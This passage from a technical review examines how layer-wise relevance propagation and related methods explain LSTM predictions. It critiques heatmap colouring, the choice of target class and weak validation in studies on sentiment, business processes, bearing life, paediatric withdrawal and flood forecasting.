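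| LRP | The input counts towards the target class | The input counts against it | The prediction score, apart from biases and stabilisers |

Arras and colleagues coloured positive scores red and negative scores blue in their 2017 heatmaps of film reviews. Squared gradients are never negative, so the heatmaps based on them were entirely red. When the target class was "very negative", "thrilling" and "must-see" got fairly high scores, and a reader could easily mistake their red colouring for evidence of a bad review.

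The colours were also scaled to the largest absolute score in each sentence, so every sentence has at least one word in the deepest colour, whether that word scored 0.2 or 6. Users can compare colours within a sentence, but they need the raw scores to compare words in different sentences.

Percentages can also be ambiguous, because they depend on the total used. *Global Prediction of Dengue Incidence Using an Explainable Artificial Intelligence‐Driven ConvLSTM* applies LRP to an LSTM with convolutions inside its cells, converts the relevances to percentages and ranks the features by absolute value. Relevances of 3 and −2 could become 300% and −200% of a prediction score of 1, or 60% and 40% of the sum of their absolute values.

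The dengue study interprets positive relevance as a sign that a feature raises the predicted number of cases. This is true of the feature's current value, but a higher value would not necessarily raise the prediction further. In a dry month, for example, below-average rainfall can have negative relevance even though more rain would raise the forecast.

### Negations and intensifiers

In 2019, Arras and colleagues averaged LRP scores over hundreds of short phrases to see how the film-review network combined words. They chose negations and intensifiers that the network classified as neutral on their own, and put them in front of the 50 words it scored highest for "positive" and the 50 it scored highest for "negative". In the table, "not", "very", "good" and "bad" each stand for a group of similar words, and the target class is the predicted class.

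| Phrase | Target class | Average relevance of each word | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | Negative | 2.5, −1.4 | 213 |
| very good | Very positive | 1.1, 4.5 | 347 |
| very bad | Very negative | 0.8, 4.3 | 173 |
| not very good | Negative | 2.74, −0.34, −2.00 | 1,745 |

In "not good", the positive word counts against the class "negative", and the negation outweighs it. The negation's score of 2.5 depends on the word that follows, so it does not mean that the network treats the negation itself as a negative word. The network classified the same negation as neutral on its own. In the 2017 heatmaps for the class "very negative", "n't" had positive relevance before words such as "funny" and negative relevance before "waste".

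An intensifier, such as "very" in "very good", has the same sign as the word it strengthens but a much smaller score. Removing "very" could lower the prediction score by more than the heatmap score for "very", because "very" may also increase the contribution of "good". Occlusion would measure this drop directly.

These averages describe only phrases that the network handled as expected. It classified 60% of all phrases with a negated positive word as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. Arras and colleagues kept the five negations that worked in at least 40% of cases ("neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor"), and kept only those phrases with them that the network classified as negative. Intensifiers moved positive words to "very positive" in only 29% of cases. The table shows what a heatmap looks like when the network has responded to a negation or intensifier, but not how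 often the network responds.

### Choosing the target class

Arras and colleagues computed heatmaps for the true class in 2017, but in 2019 they recommended using the predicted class to explain single predictions. They had found heatmaps for the predicted class more helpful, though they did not measure this. Users often have to use the predicted class because they don't know the true class of a new input.

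When the network misclassifies a sentence, a word's colour can reverse depending on which class the heatmap explains. For example, the network classified the very positive sentence "it never fails to engage us" as very negative. The word "fails" is deep blue in the heatmap for "very positive", because it counts against that class, but it appears as strong evidence in favour in the heatmap for "very negative". Both heatmaps suggest that "fails" contributed to the mistake.

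The heatmaps for two classes are not always opposites. If "dull" contributes 2 to the score for "negative" and 2 to the score for "very negative", it is red in both heatmaps, although it does not favour either class over the other. To see what decided between the classes, a user can explain the difference between their prediction scores. With the epsilon-rule and no stabiliser, this amounts to subtracting one set of word scores from the other, which gives "dull" a score of 0. Subtraction works here because the backward pass divides relevance in the same proportions for both classes below the output layer, but it does not work for squared gradients.

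### "It never fails to engage us"

The 2019 heatmap for this sentence suggests that the network ignored "never" and relied on "fails". Arras and colleagues followed it up by running the network on shorter sentences:

| Sentence | Predicted class |
|---|---|
| it never fails to engage us | Very negative |
| engages us | Positive |
| never engages us | Negative |
| fails to engage us | Very negative |

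The second and third sentences show that the network can use "never" to reverse a positive word. The last sentence gets the same class as the full sentence, so "never" did not change the class there, which is consistent with the heatmap. Comparing the prediction scores too would show whether "never" had a smaller effect.

Arras and colleagues suspected that the strong sentiment of "fails" had outweighed "never", but their experiment with short phrases suggests a broader cause. When they put negations in front of negative words, the network classified 81% of the phrases as negative, 18% as very negative and 1% as neutral. It had hardly learned that a negation can soften a negative word, perhaps because such phrases are rarer in the training data. Testing "never" with milder words than "fails" would help to separate the two explanations.

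Another misclassified sentence shows why one follow-up test may not be enough. The network classified "ecks this one off your must-see list", a very negative sentence, as very positive. It correctly classified "a must-see film" as very positive and "neither a must-see film" as very negative, but it also classified "never a must-see film" as very positive. Someone who had tried only "neither" would have concluded that the network handled negation of "must-see" correctly.

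### Telling a bad model from a bad method

The follow-up sentences test the network without relying on an explanation method, so they are a useful check on the heatmap. If the network responds to the changes as the heatmap suggests, an odd heatmap probably reflects odd behavior in the network. If changing a high-scoring input has no effect, the explanation method may be wrong, although saturation or another input with the same information can also hide an effect.

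Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used this approach on image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people around it. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had a source tag in the corner, and one classifier's LRP heatmaps highlighted it. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse", so the strange heatmaps had correctly revealed a fault in the classifier. Cutting out the tag hardly affected a second classifier, whose heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider.

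A user who looks at heatmaps one by one can also miss a fault. The second classifier partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of their pictures, which was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by hand. They found it only after software grouped similar heatmaps, and then confirmed it by changing the padding.

A user can test the explanation method by resetting the output layer's weights and checking whether the heatmap changes, or by trying the method on a task with a known answer.

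In 2017, Arras and colleagues wrote that explanations can only be "as good" as the network. That limit applies to how sensible a heatmap looks, but not to how accurately it describes the network. Their network misclassified more than half of the sentences, so an accurate method should produce many odd heatmaps. Conversely, Higgs and colleagues warn that an explanation may match what a scientist already believes and still misrepresent how the model works.

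### Predicting the next step in a business process

In *XNAP*, Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues (2020) applied the 2017 LRP rules to a bidirectional LSTM that predicts the next step in a business process. They trained it on records from a software company's helpdesk, where it predicted the next step correctly 84.0% of the time, and from a paint company's order system, where it was correct 75.5% of the time.

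Weinzierl and colleagues then showed heatmaps for two randomly chosen cases from each set. "Resolve ticket" had high relevance when the network predicted that a case would end, and "Record Invoice Receipt" had high relevance for the prediction "Clear Invoice". These links make sense, but they did not delete or replace steps to check whether the predictions depended on them. A method that only highlighted steps that often come just before the predicted one might produce equally convincing heatmaps.

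The display rescales positive scores to between 0.5 and 1 and negative scores to between 0 and 0.5. If the software scales the positive and negative scores separately, a highest score of 5 and a lowest score of −0.1 both get the strongest colour for their sign. An analyst could then mistake very weak evidence against a prediction for strong evidence.

Weinzierl and colleagues illustrate the intended use with a loan application for which the network predicts "Decline application" and the step "Add details" has high relevance. They conclude that the application lacks important details. But the heatmap shows only that "Add details" counted towards the prediction, not that anything is missing or that supplying more details would change the decision. LRP also has difficulty showing the effect of a step that never happened, because the network represents an absent step as a zero, which gets almost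 no relevance.

Weinzierl and colleagues planned a user study and a workshop with process analysts to find out whether such heatmaps help analysts. A useful study would test whether analysts can predict the network's response to a changed case better with the heatmap than without it. If the study asked only whether they find the heatmap convincing, a plausible but wrong heatmap could score well.

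### Estimating the remaining life of a machine

*A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, the December 2025 study that divides an LSTM's relevance according to absolute weights, predicts how long ball and roller bearings will last from their vibrations. Convolutional layers process the signals, and three LSTM layers follow. To pass relevance from hidden unit $h$ of an LSTM layer to input feature $i$, the study uses

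$$R_i = \sum_h \frac{|w_{ih}|}{\sum_f |w_{fh}|}\,R_h$$

where $f$ runs over all the input features. The study calls this LRP-0, but its own definition of LRP-0 divides relevance by the contributions $x_i w_{ih}$, which include the input values. Suppose a hidden unit has a relevance of 1 and weights of 2 and −1 for its two inputs:

| Input values | Scores from contributions | Scores from absolute weights |
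|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 3 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 and −1 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

The absolute-weight formula cannot distinguish evidence for a longer life from evidence for a shorter one. It also has no terms for the gates, cell state or recurrent weights, so it cannot trace a prediction back to an earlier time step.

The finished heatmaps still change from one input to another because the rules for the convolutional layers do use the input values, and this makes the fault in the LSTM layers hard to see. The study's rule for activation functions is also a problem because it multiplies relevance by the neuron's output. A neuron with an output of 3 passes on three times the relevance it received.

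The heatmaps highlighted peaks and fluctuations in the vibration signal, and the standard deviation of the vertical vibration had the most relevance among the computed features. The study concludes that the network relies on physically relevant features, but its only evidence is how the heatmaps look. A simple first check would be to replace the standard deviation with its average value and measure how much the predicted life changes.

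### Withdrawal symptoms in intensive care

Song, Patel and colleagues (2025) went beyond visual inspection in *FIR-LSTM*. Their LSTM uses 24 hours of hospital records to predict whether a child in intensive care will show withdrawal symptoms from sedatives or opioids in the next four hours. They developed it on 2,100 patients, and it ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one about 83% of the time. LRP gave the most relevance to temperature and heart rate, and more to recent measurements than to older ones.

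To check the relevance scores, Song and colleagues shuffled the values of three features and measured the loss of accuracy. Shuffling the record of earlier withdrawal episodes caused a pronounced loss, while shuffling the duration of treatment with the sedative midazolam or the number of previous time periods caused a modest one. Shuffling the withdrawal record only in the latest period reduced accuracy more than shuffling it only in an earlier one, in line with the LRP scores.

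This shows that the network uses those features, but it doesn't test the main LRP result. Song and colleagues did not shuffle temperature or heart rate. They chose the three features because their values change steadily over time, which made the results easier to interpret. The record of earlier withdrawal mattered a great deal in the test but had only moderate relevance.

The software scaled continuous features to between 0 and 1, which could have affected the ranking. A feature at its minimum has a value of zero, so it gets almost no relevance. A dangerously low blood pressure could therefore be nearly invisible in the heatmap. Drug doses, which are often zero, may rank lower than vital signs for the same reason.

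The backward pass also loses relevance, although Song and colleagues describe it as conserving relevance at every step. At the output gate, it multiplies relevance by the gate value and by the slope of tanh. With a gate value of 0.8 and a cell state of 1, 34% of the relevance remains. It then multiplies the new content's share by the input gate value, which reduces that share further. Relevance that travels back through several hidden states shrinks repeatedly, which could exaggerate the importance of recent measurements.

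### Soil water and floods

In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) compared explanation scores with a physical hydrology model. They used data simulated by that model to train an LSTM to predict how water moves through the soil of a small catchment in the Yangtze basin. They computed the scores with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines.

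They grouped locations by how the scores changed during one period of rain. The three groups corresponded to the dry hillslopes, the saturated ground along the channel and the riverside land that became saturated after the rain. On the riverside land, the score for soil moisture began to climb steeply about two hours after the rain started, around the time the stream rose abruptly. Grouping locations by soil moisture itself did not produce comparable regions.

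This match is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking heatmap, because the groups and the timing could have differed from the reference. But the training data came from the same physical model as the reference, and Ye and colleagues examined only one rainfall event. The match supports their interpretation of the catchment more than it tests whether the scores describe the LSTM accurately.

In *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separate these two questions. They tested four flood-forecasting models, none of them an LSTM, against simulations that started from the same history but had different future rainfall, sea levels or gate settings. They also ran untrained copies of the models to check that correct responses came from training and not from the models' design.

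On a simulated coastal network, all four models correctly ranked locations by the effect of rain and reproduced 70% to 97% of the size of that effect, but they failed to reproduce how a storm surge travels inland. Two models with similar accuracy responded very differently to extra rain, and one often predicted a lower flood peak where the simulation produced a higher one. Both passed the only check possible with real observations. Zheng and colleagues therefore graded explanations of what drove real floods as "not checkable", since nobody can rerun a real flood with less rain.
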